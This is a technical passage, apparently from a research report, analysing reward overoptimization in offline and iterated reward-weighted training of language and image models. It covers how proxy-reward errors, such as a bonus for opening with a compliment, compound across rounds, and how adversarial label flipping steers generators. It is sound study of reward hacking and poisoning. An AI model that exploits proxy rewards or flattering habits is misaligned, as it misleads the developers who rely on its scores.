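Offline RL experiments on simulated robots provide a more extreme test, in which the reward is deliberately wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. On many datasets, the agents still performed well. In a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than both the policy that had collected the data and a policy trained to imitate it. A few even outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

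Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of two conditions. First, the algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences the data don't show. An agent therefore learns to remain in situations covered by the data for as long as it can. Second, the data are biased toward good behaviour. In the hopping task, a recording ends when the robot falls, so most long recordings show robots that hopped well. An agent that learns to stay within the data therefore learns to stay upright, whatever reward it receives.

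A small grid world illustrates the mechanism. The agent's task was to reach a key while avoiding lava, and recordings ended early if the agent touched lava. A pessimistic algorithm treated these short recordings as having the lowest possible return, so it learned to reach the key even from negated rewards. An agent that imitated the data failed because the data also included bad paths.

Without this bias, the protection largely disappeared. In a running task where every recording had the same length, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. When the data came from a mixture of policies, agents could stay within it by behaving well or badly, and they needed an accurate reward to choose between the two. Wider coverage therefore lets an agent perform better with the right reward, but also makes it more vulnerable to a wrong one.

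Only part of this carries over to reward-weighted language models. The survival instinct depends on planning many steps ahead to avoid situations outside the data, whereas the weighted loss imitates whole responses. If every reward is zero, the exponential weights are all equal and training becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If the dataset contains only good responses, the ideal policy will be good under any set of weights. That robustness comes from the developers' choice of data and doesn't depend on pessimism.

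The normal model from the discussion of selection on noise shows what this robustness costs. Suppose the reward is perfectly accurate, with a standard deviation of 1 among responses to a prompt. Exponential weights raise the ideal policy's mean true reward by 1/β, and negating the reward lowers it by the same amount:

| β | Change with the right reward | Change with the negated reward |
|---|---|---|
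| 5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +2 | −2 |

At β = 5, the value Hu and colleagues used in their experiment, reweighting has little effect on the quality of responses, whether the reward is perfect or completely reversed. Narrowing the range of quality in the dataset has a similar effect, because if all the responses to a prompt are equally good, no choice of weights can change their average quality.

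Li and colleagues recommend testing offline algorithms with deliberately wrong rewards, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. The equal-weight run by Baheti and colleagues serves as the zero-reward version of this test. Runs with shuffled or negated scores would show how much damage a bad reward model could do at the same settings.

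## Do offline methods overoptimize when they move as far from the reference policy?

A policy that stays close to the reference policy can't overoptimize much, so an offline method may look safe only because its policy moved so little. Comparing methods at the same KL divergence from the reference removes that explanation. However, most experiments that do this use losses that compare pairs of responses, so their results apply only partly to reward weighting.

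### What to hold equal

The ranking of two methods can depend on whether a comparison matches them on training steps, proxy reward or KL divergence. These invented results show how, with gains counted from the reference policy:

| Method | Training steps | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 4,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Online | 500 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Online | 1,000 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
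| Online | 4,000 | 36 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

When both methods are 4 nats from the reference policy, the offline method has gained more true reward but has also exploited the proxy more, with a gap between proxy and true gains of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the online method. The offline method has the higher true reward and the smaller gap after 4,000 steps, but the online method has both at a proxy gain of 1.0.

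Comparing methods after the same number of training steps shows what a given recipe produces, but it can make a fast method look worse even if developers could have stopped it earlier. Comparing them at equal proxy reward measures exploitation most directly, because it shows how much of the same apparent gain is real, but it works only if both methods optimize the same proxy. Any two methods can be compared at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, but they may differ in how much they optimize the reward per nat of divergence.

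### Gold reward per unit of KL

Gao and colleagues describe that difference with two formulas. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and fit the gain in gold reward as

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and
- d(a − b log d) for online RL,

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

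Both formulas rise and then fall. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The RL formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. RL therefore declines more slowly relative to its peak.

The constants a and b help separate two kinds of exploitation. The first is selection on noise, which is present from the start. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the amount by which its slope exceeds a reflects this selection. The second is exploitation of errors that grow as responses leave the reward model's training distribution. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to these errors. Larger reward models had smaller b, while a stayed about the same for RL.

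Best-of-n improves and overoptimizes at a smaller KL divergence than RL does. Its divergence grows only with log n. Each RL step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Fine-tuning on the best of n responses aims to match best-of-n sampling, so the resulting policy could also overoptimize at a KL divergence where an RL policy is still improving. A small divergence therefore isn't evidence that offline filtering prevents overoptimization.

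RL and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. RL starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward later peaks higher. Best-of-n, which selects from a fixed distribution, therefore exploited the reward model less at first but improved less overall.

Even two RL runs at the same KL divergence can exploit a reward model to different degrees. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence but not a measurably higher gold score, so the penalty affected gold reward much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

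### Online and offline training at equal KL

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed comparison at equal KL divergence, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, where people judge answers from competing chatbots. Their gold standard was an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one. They used it to relabel every pair in the training data.

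The policies and the proxy preference models had 770 million parameters. Before the main experiments, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the initial policy on both the winning and the losing responses from all four datasets, so its responses resembled the offline data.

Online and offline training used the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). For a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, let

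m = log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)].

IPO minimizes (m − c)², where m is how far training has raised the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, and c is a fixed target margin that shrinks as regularization gets stronger. The offline version trained on the gold-labeled pairs. The online version fitted a proxy preference model to those pairs, then repeatedly sampled two responses from the current policy and used the proxy to label the winner.

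Tang and colleagues measured quality as the win rate on 2,048 prompts against a fixed policy that they had trained online with the gold model. The gold model also judged which response won. They used one group of settings for online training but pooled offline runs with different learning rates, regularization strengths and lengths of up to 20,000 steps.

In both versions, performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Online training generally did better at equal divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two.

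Staying offline therefore didn't prevent overoptimization. The offline runs also had better labels, which came directly from the gold model, while the online runs relied on a smaller copy of it. Because both versions used the same loss, the comparison avoids some of the problems of comparing best-of-n with RL.

But the results don't show which version exploited a reward model more. The offline runs had no reward model to exploit, so their decline came from overfitting a finite set of comparisons. A lower win rate at the same divergence could also mean that a policy moved in directions unrelated to quality. Measuring exploitation would require a proxy score for both versions.

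The online runs do support the premise that reward errors get worse away from the data. As the policy moved away from the original pairs, agreement between the proxy preference model and the gold model on the policy's new responses fell steadily. Online training still came out ahead, so on these tasks the benefit of access to better responses outweighed the loss of accuracy.

### The same data in a different order

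Online training might do better because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair the online run generated, along with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because both start from the same policy and make the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs, which keeps the coverage the same but breaks the link between each response and the policy being trained.

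With the IPO loss, offline training on the shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, but extensive shuffling reduced performance. For this loss, coverage alone couldn't explain the online advantage, because the pairs also had to be reasonably close to what the policy would currently generate.

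Training on higher-quality responses didn't help either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs of responses with the final online policies, which had high win rates, and labeled them with the gold model. Offline IPO on these pairs improved only slightly on the initial policy and remained far worse than the online policies. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the initial policy.

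Training with a weighted likelihood would probably give different results on the same data. IPO trains the policy to tell which of two strong responses is stronger, and can reduce its loss without making either more likely. Winning responses in the original dataset lost probability in every kind of run, and lost the most in offline runs. Maximum likelihood trains the policy to imitate the strong responses directly, so even equal weights should move its quality toward that of the policy that wrote them.

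### Training only on the winner

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with a best-of-2 loss, −log π(y_w | x), which trains on the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. This is reward-weighted training with weights of 1 and 0, so it is the closest of their experiments to the offline methods in this report.

Online training kept its advantage at equal KL divergence on two of the three datasets reported. On the third, Chat Arena, there was little difference, and offline training may have been slightly better at higher divergences. Imitating the winning responses may be enough on that dataset.

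This time, offline best-of-2 training on shuffled online data closely followed the online curve over the range of divergences that the runs reached. The two runs differed only in the order of the data, so freshness itself contributed little. Ordinary offline training gave a different curve because it lacked the responses that the online run had found. Its labels can't explain the gap, because they came from the more accurate gold model.

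The likelihood and IPO losses probably differ because a winner's contribution to the likelihood loss always pushes its probability up. The effect of an IPO pair depends on the current margin between the two responses, and lowering the probability of an already unlikely loser can shift probability to undesirable responses.

The best-of-2 result is also consistent with how little one round of selection can change the policy. Picking the better of two responses from the reference policy moves the ideal policy by at most log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19 nats, and raises a normally distributed reward by about 0.56 standard deviations. Offline training on such data can learn little more from the selection, although extra epochs can move the policy further by making it memorize particular responses. Online training repeats this small selection, each time from an improved policy, so it reaches responses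 that are rare in the original dataset.

This result fits the idea that a fixed dataset protects a policy by omitting exploits, but it weakens the case that offline training itself protects the policy. The shuffled dataset contained whatever the online search had found and the proxy had scored highly, including any exploits, and training on it offline gave roughly the same result as training online. Developers who build a dataset from an RL-trained policy's outputs may therefore carry over its exploits.

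On two of the three datasets, ordinary offline training lost more from missing good responses than it gained from missing bad ones and having better labels. A worse proxy or a longer online run could change that balance.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy. With larger policies, the best offline result moved slowly closer to the best online one, but a gap remained. On two of the three tasks in this test, offline training on shuffled online data caught up faster, which suggests that coverage explains more of the gap as models grow.

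### Overoptimization in DPO-type methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in purely offline training (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a fixed margin. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven regularization strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

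As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell for all three losses. With weak regularization, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of a single epoch, then got worse as the divergence kept growing, so overoptimization doesn't require repeated passes over the data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

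Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so we can't tell from the curves whether offline preference training behaves more like RL or more like selection from a fixed pool.

Some of the decline was related to length. Rafailov and colleagues regressed each policy's log-probability ratio, log π/π_ref, on the length of its responses. The relationship was stronger for smaller models and for policies held close to the reference policy. Their explanation is that a policy relies more on simple features, such as length, when it has limited capacity or can't move far from the reference policy. A penalty on length changed the curves but didn't stop overoptimization.

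A policy near the reference policy could therefore be relying on a crude cue such as length, which is another reason not to treat a small KL divergence as evidence of safety. The same could happen with reward-weighted training.

The main explanation for the decline applies less well to reward-weighted training. Like Xu and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO-type losses constrain only the relative probabilities of responses in the dataset. In a toy problem, they fine-tuned a small network on the preferred response, then trained it on a single preference. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. A weighted likelihood penalizes that shift on the training prompts, so we can't infer from the rise and fall in DPO-type methods where, or whether, reward-weighted training would peak.

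Only narrower conclusions carry over. A fixed dataset doesn't by itself guarantee that more training helps, and performance may decline while training loss or classification accuracy keeps improving. In these experiments, neither measure predicted win rates well among models of the same size.

### A stronger penalty for rare responses

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues add their χ² penalty to DPO. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Adding a χ² penalty lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11, up to constant factors.

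χ²-preference optimization (χPO) changes one line of DPO. DPO treats β log z as a response's implied reward, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). χPO uses β(z + log z) instead, and clips extreme differences between implied rewards. When z is large, the added term means that raising the response's probability further requires a much larger increase in implied reward than under DPO.

One of their examples has four possible responses and n comparisons between samples from the reference policy. For n = 100, the reference policy gives A half the time, B and C 0.5% each, and D the remaining 49%. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for both C and D. There is about a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears among the 200 sampled responses. If so, the comparisons fit the true rewards no better than they fit a version with the rewards of B and C swapped.

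Suppose training settles on the swapped version, which gives C a reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the ideal policies are:

| Policy | A | C | D | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 49% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 40% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| χ² and KL penalties | 93% | 3% | 4% | 0.47 |
| Exponential weights on the 200 samples | 99% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.50 |

Training with the KL penalty produces a policy worse than the starting policy, because the trained policy favours a response that never appears in the data. Huang and colleagues prove that in this type of problem, a β large enough to prevent this also prevents useful improvement.

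In the last row, the same wrong reward model does no harm, because nobody sampled C. A larger dataset would remove this protection, as in the earlier example with one overrated response. With 10,000 scored samples, exponential weights would again give C roughly 60% of the probability.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against another policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C measures how well the reference policy covers that other policy. The bound for DPO instead depends on the worst-covered policy that training could have chosen. They conclude that overoptimization comes partly from the algorithms and not just from limited data. The constant in χPO's bound is large and grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the bound assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy.

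### Correcting for stale data

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) examines why the regularization in DPO-type losses weakens during training. The paper expands the loss around the reference policy. One term raises the margin m, and another penalizes m². If the current policy generates the pairs, the gradient of the m² term matches that of a KL penalty. If the reference policy generates them, the gradients match only at the start of training. Once the policy has moved away from the reference, the m² term can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and let probability shift to responses outside the data.

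Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by

[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] × [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)],

with a cap to prevent extreme values. This importance weight makes old pairs count about as much as they would if the current policy were generating the data. It can't add responses that the dataset lacks. When the policy leaves the data, the weights shrink toward zero and the updates fade, so the method works partly by stopping itself early.

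The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model on summarization, with a gold reward model supplying both the training preferences and the final judgments. Under weak regularization (β = 0.01), DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The importance-weighted version levelled off at about 30 nats without declining. χPO was the only earlier method in the comparison that also avoided overoptimization at this setting.

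Resisting overoptimization didn't always produce the best policy. In separate tests of instruction following with β = 0.05, the results were:

| Method | Anthropic dialogue, win rate judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

χPO did worse than DPO on two of the three measures, so its stronger penalty may have blocked useful changes as well as harmful ones.

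Importance weights could have the opposite effect in reward-weighted training. Suppose the reference policy generated the data. Multiplying each response's weight w by π/π_ref turns the average update into

average of [w ∇log π] over responses from π = ∇ (average of w under π).

Training would then maximize the average weight, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on the response with the largest weight. Minimizing the ordinary weighted loss instead fits the model to a reweighted version of the whole dataset. In DPO, the correction restores a penalty that the loss already contains, but a weighted likelihood has no such penalty. Developers would have to add one or rely on the cap, which limits the correction.

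### When fresh samples matter

How much a method gains from new samples depends on where the good responses lie relative to the reference policy and the preference data. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) built tasks in which they knew the true reward but trained against a learned reward model. In one task, the best response was as short as possible, which the reference policy rarely produced. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which was common. A third also rewarded short responses, but took most of its preference data from a distribution unlike the reference policy.

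They varied how many responses the policy generated before each refresh while keeping each update's batch size fixed. When the policy generates more responses per refresh, more updates use stale ones. They tested PPO, REINFORCE (a simpler policy-gradient method), and reward-weighted regression with exponential weights.

On the two tasks that rewarded short responses, fresher samples generally led to higher true reward with all three methods. On the average-length task, freshness made little difference, and the runs with the freshest samples were sometimes unstable. The pattern for short responses also appeared in a more realistic test, where a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained on instruction data with reward-weighted regression reached a lower gold reward when its samples were refreshed less often.

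These runs nearly isolate the effect of the data's source under a reward-weighted loss, because they all use the same loss and reward model. But even the runs with the stalest data kept resampling, so none used a single fixed dataset. Tajwar and colleagues also compared the runs by training steps rather than at equal KL divergence, so the runs with fresher samples may have done better mainly because their policies moved faster.

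The length tasks also gave the policy little to exploit. When shorter is always better, a reward model that learns this rule is still correct for responses shorter than any in its training data.

When a policy was trained on the best of several responses, two updates per sample worked better than one, but many more could hurt. Tajwar and colleagues explain that a likelihood loss on old samples pulls the policy back toward the one that generated them. This slows the search for better responses, and it should slow the search for exploits in the same way.

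*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, varies the training data while keeping the DPO loss and its settings the same. Offline DPO used existing comparisons of summaries. The version described as online sampled 25 responses per prompt from the supervised policy and used a reward model trained on the same comparisons to pick the best and worst. With the same number of updates, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy won 56.1% of contests against human-written summaries when trained with online DPO and 49.7% when trained with offline DPO. A second epoch of offline DPO raised its win rate only to 52.2%. For a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the win rates were 60.8% online and 54.9% offline.

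All 25 responses came from the starting policy rather than later versions of it, so the winning method is more like a single pass over a fixed, self-generated dataset than like PPO. Its advantage came from the model's own responses and the reward model's selection among them, and offline reward-weighted training can use both. The paper suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more than a policy from the same comparisons.

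None of these experiments isolates the effect of the data source under a reward-weighted loss at equal KL divergence. Tang and colleagues' best-of-2 runs come closest, but their ordinary offline data had gold labels while the online data had proxy labels. A direct test would train one policy on responses from the reference policy and another on responses from the current policy, with the same proxy reward model and weighted loss, and compare their proxy and gold rewards at the same divergence.

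## What does repeated reweighting and resampling do to a reward model's bias in theory?

When training alternates between resampling and reweighting, each round starts from a policy that earlier rounds have moved toward high scores. A reward error too small to matter in one round can therefore dominate the policy after several rounds.

### How rounds add up

Let π₀ be the policy before the first round. In each round, suppose developers draw unlimited responses from the latest policy, weight them by exp(r/β) using the same reward model, and fit the new policy exactly. The first round gives π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(r/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". The second multiplies π₁ by the same weight, so after t rounds

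π_t ∝ π₀ exp(t r/β).

A single round at β/t would give the same policy as t rounds at β. Ten rounds at β = 5, the mild setting that Hu and colleagues used, therefore equal one round at β = 0.5. Over their range of scores, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights rises from 2.7 after one round at β = 5 to about 22,000 after ten.

Over many rounds, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy π₀ grows faster than the sum of the divergences between successive policies. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a round at β = 5 raises the average reward by 0.2 and moves the policy 0.02 nats from the previous one. After 25 rounds, the average has risen by 5 standard deviations and the policy is 12.5 nats from π₀, although the divergences between successive policies sum to only 0.5 nats. Developers who checked only those divergences would miss most of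 the movement away from π₀.

The optimum of online RL with a KL penalty stays proportional to π₀ exp(r/β) however long training lasts, because the penalty always refers to the original policy, π₀. Repeated reweighting has no such fixed reference, so with enough rounds it can optimize the reward model more strongly than penalized online RL does. Multiplying each weight by π₀/π_t would restore the fixed reference in the exact case.

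Other weights compound in their own ways:

| Rule applied in every round | Equivalent single round on samples from π₀ |
|---|---|
| Exponential weights with β | Exponential weights with β/t |
| Best of n responses per prompt | Best of nᵗ |
| Top fraction q for each prompt | Top fraction qᵗ |
| Scores above a fixed threshold | The same threshold |

If no two responses tie in reward, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵏ. The best of n samples scores below x only if all n do, so each round raises the probability of scoring below x to the power n. Five rounds of best-of-4 therefore match best-of-1,024 but use 20 samples per prompt instead of 1,024. Best-of-n normally needs too many samples to optimize a reward model very hard, and resampling removes that limit. Huang and colleagues found that the worst-case damage from reward errors grows with √n, so it is 16 times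 larger after five rounds of best-of-4 than after one.

In the exact case, a fixed threshold has no further effect after the first round, because every remaining response already passes it. The selection pressure keeps growing only if the rule still gives some of the remaining responses more weight than others, or if developers raise the threshold.

### How an undeserved bonus spreads

Suppose 10% of the initial policy's responses have some stylistic feature, such as opening with a compliment, and the reward model gives them an undeserved bonus of 0.5β. The feature is otherwise unrelated to reward. Each round then multiplies its odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Its share is

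0.1 e^(0.5t) / (0.1 e^(0.5t) + 0.9),

which is about 15.5% after one round, 57.5% after five and 94% after ten.

The first round raises the feature's share by 5.5 percentage points and the fifth by about 12, so early checks can understate the problem. A smaller bonus only delays the outcome. At 0.05β, the feature would reach 94% after 100 rounds instead of 10.

If the feature is harmless, this is exploitation without overoptimization. Over ten rounds, the feature adds about 0.42β of proxy reward and no true reward, while training continues to select for real quality. Overoptimization can follow if quality nears a ceiling while too much of the feature becomes harmful, as often happens with length. The number of rounds acts as 1/β, so stopping earlier has the same effect as choosing milder weights.

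Large errors on rare responses compound too. In the earlier example with one overrated response, weights with β = 5 looked safe because they gave that response only 0.5% of the probability after one round. Repeating the process with fresh samples raises its share to 2%, 10%, 34% and 70% in rounds two to five.

### Fresh samples and repeated passes

Training for more epochs on one dataset with the same weights doesn't increase the optimization pressure, because the weighted loss keeps the same minimum. Raising the reward threshold during training does increase it, but can only concentrate weight on responses already in the dataset.

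Resampling can produce combinations of habits that are too rare to appear in a fixed dataset. Suppose there are ten independent stylistic habits, each present in 10% of responses and each with a bonus of 0.5β. The reference policy produces a response with all ten once in 10 billion responses. The most extreme of 100,000 sampled responses would typically have six or seven, which is the most that a fixed dataset of that size could reinforce. After ten exact rounds of resampling, each habit appears in 94% of responses, and about 55% of responses have all ten.

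A real network could reach these responses even if it sampled none of them at the start. If it learns the habits separately, each round makes all of them more common, and the next set of samples contains responses that combine more of them for the reward model to score. A single pass over fixed data rules out this step-by-step search.

### Choosing among K samples

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop of this kind without assuming exponential weights from the start. The motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows a user four images for a prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and the chosen images end up in a public dataset that later models may train on.

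In their model, each round draws K responses from the current policy and keeps response k with probability

exp(r_k) / [exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)].

This is soft best-of-n with β = 1, repeated each round. An exact fit to the chosen responses multiplies the probability of a response y by

H(y) = average of K exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_{K−1})],

where the average runs over K − 1 competing samples from the current policy. The fraction inside can't exceed K, so no response can become more than K times as likely in one round. With small K, this limits how much a single selection can change the policy. But the limits multiply, and after ten rounds with K = 4 the ceiling is about a million.

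As K grows, the sum in the denominator approaches its expected value, and H(y) approaches exp(r(y)) divided by its average. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that t rounds then give the same policy as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t. Repeated rounds therefore maximize reward under a penalty that weakens with each round, even though each round only imitates selected samples.

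A small K slows the growth of a bias but doesn't stop it. If the reward model compares only two samples at a time (K = 2) and all other rewards are equal, the feature with a bonus of 0.5 grows from 10% of responses to 12% after one round, 26% after five and 53% after ten. It reaches 94% after 20 rounds, twice as many as exponential weights need.

Another of their results gives the speed of improvement. The average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

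((K − 1)/K) × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest reward the initial policy can reach. Selection makes more progress when responses differ more in reward, and progress stops when they all score the same. The result concerns exp(r), but the average of r can't fall either, because H rises with reward and so has a non-negative covariance with it.

The mean of exp(r) converges to its maximum, and the variance of exp(r) goes to zero. If the initial policy π₀ gives positive probability to the highest-reward responses, the policy converges to π₀ restricted to those responses, so they keep their relative frequencies while the probability of all other responses goes to zero.

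The reward in these theorems is the score used to select responses. If that score is a proxy, the guarantee of improvement applies to proxy reward, and the final policy produces the responses with the highest proxy reward, whether or not they are good. The final policy can only produce responses that had nonzero probability under the initial policy, but this provides almost no protection because a language model gives almost every response nonzero probability.

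### Mixing in reference data

Ferbach and colleagues also study training sets that combine selected responses with data from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data or the initial policy's own unselected output. There are λ parts of selected data to one part of reference data, and the process starts from the reference distribution. The average of exp(r) then stays above its starting value in every later round, by at least

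λ/(1 + λ)³ × ((K − 1)/K) × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

where the variance is that of the reference distribution. If λ < 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference also stays below

−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

however many rounds follow.

The condition requires reference data to make up more than (K − 1)/K of each training set, which is half for K = 2, three quarters for K = 4 and 90% for K = 10. With K = 4 and 80% reference data, the divergence never exceeds about 1.4 nats. The proof gives the stronger guarantee that no response ever becomes more than four times as likely as under the reference. By the inequality of Huang and colleagues, such a cap also limits how much the reward model's average error can grow. The cap limits improvement too, because an excellent response that was rare at the start must stay fairly rare.

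Smaller shares of reference data can still help. In the earlier example of a feature with a bonus of 0.5β and exact exponential weights, the feature's share approaches 100% without reference data. If every round includes responses from the initial policy, the share settles at about 19% when those responses make up half the data, 57% when they make up a fifth and 78% when they make up a tenth.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that, without reference data, an arbitrarily small reward error can produce a final policy that has no responses in common with the one that training on the true reward would give. This can happen when some responses score just below the best. For example, suppose two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0.99. Exact training on the true reward ends with a policy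 that gives only the first, but if the reward model overrates the second by 0.02, the final policy gives only the second.

This result holds in the limit, which can take many rounds to approach. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the second response would need about 460 rounds to reach 99%. A developer who runs five rounds should therefore worry much more about large errors than tiny ones. Switching between two nearly equal responses also reduces true reward very little, though it can remove useful variety.

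If the share α of reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K, Zhao and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a single limit whatever its starting point. They also show that reward errors of at most η change the probability of any set of responses by at most

ηρ / (4(1 − ρ)), where ρ = K(1 − α),

in any round. With K = 4 and α = 80%, an error of 0.1 can move at most 10% of the probability. Whether the process always converges with less reference data and finite K remains open. For unlimited K, they prove convergence under a much weaker condition on α.

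### Bias amplification in image models

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They started with an image generator already trained on the 50,000 training images. In each round, they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 with the K-choice rule, and trained the generator on those. A classifier with 92.39% test accuracy supplied the reward.

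In one run, the reward was five times the classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes, as the theory predicts for a reward that explicitly favours one class.

A second run used the classifier's confidence in its top class as the reward. This reward isn't supposed to favour any subject, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The average reward rose steadily, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. Three independent runs gave similar curves. The classifier's uneven confidence acted like the undeserved bonus in the stylistic example, because it was small for any single image but repeated in every round.

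Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, went up, while a measure of overall distance from the real distribution got much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute the worse distance mostly to the unequal classes. Grading images one at a time could have missed the bias.

In an experiment that mixed two parts real images with one part selected images, class proportions stayed roughly uniform, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. The KL bound covers that mixture only when each choice is between two images. The experiment kept one image in twenty, which suggests that it compared more than two at a time, so real data may stabilize training more than the theorem guarantees.

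### Corrupted judgments

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the model to a case where a fraction φ of the selections come from people who want to mislead the developer. Honest users choose by a reward r and malicious users by another reward, s. When K is large, their update rule implies that the average of exp(r) changes in each round by

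(1 − φ) Var(exp(r)) / mean(exp(r)) + φ Cov(exp(r), exp(s)) / mean(exp(s)).

If the two rewards are positively correlated, both terms keep raising honest users' reward. If the correlation is negative, the second term lowers that reward and can outweigh the first.

Strong preferences among a minority can keep a bad response in circulation. Suppose the policy almost always gives response A, which 80% of selectors prefer to response B by one reward point, while the other 20% prefer B by 1.5 points. When B is rare, each round multiplies its probability by

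0.8 × e^(−1) + 0.2 × e^(1.5) ≈ 1.19,

so it spreads, and its share settles near 9%. Averaging the two groups' rewards before selection would favour A by half a point, and B would disappear. How a developer combines judgments therefore affects which errors survive repeated rounds.

Wei and Zhang's experiments corrupted the reward model's training labels, which is closer to ordinary reward-weighted training. Honest users preferred CIFAR-10 classes in a fixed order, starting with airplanes. Wei and Zhang flipped 20% of the preference labels, trained a reward model on the result, and used it to choose 25,000 of an image generator's 50,000 outputs for each round of retraining. When they flipped labels at random, the generator still produced a reasonable share of the favourite classes, though results varied a lot between runs. When an algorithm chose which labels to flip, the generator moved toward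 the least preferred classes and true reward fell round after round.

After one round, the average true reward was 6.36 with honest labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the various targeted attacks. The damage therefore depended less on the number of wrong labels than on whether the errors pointed in a consistent direction. The same is true of unintentional errors.

Adding real images moved the class proportions back toward those of the real data but didn't make the generator produce more of what users preferred. Reference data limits drift caused by a corrupted reward but provides no information about which responses are better.

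Two models that train on each other's selected outputs can also pass on biases. In one experiment in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), two image models had conflicting preferences, and raising the share of selected data for one model increased its reward and lowered the other's.

### Bias from the learner itself

Repeated training can amplify a bias even if the reward model has none. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains this with iterated learning, a cognitive science theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Every learner starts with the same prior beliefs about which rules are likely. A rule can be any tendency that connects prompts to responses, such as answering briefly. Each learner observes examples from its predecessor, settles on the most probable rule and produces examples for its successor.

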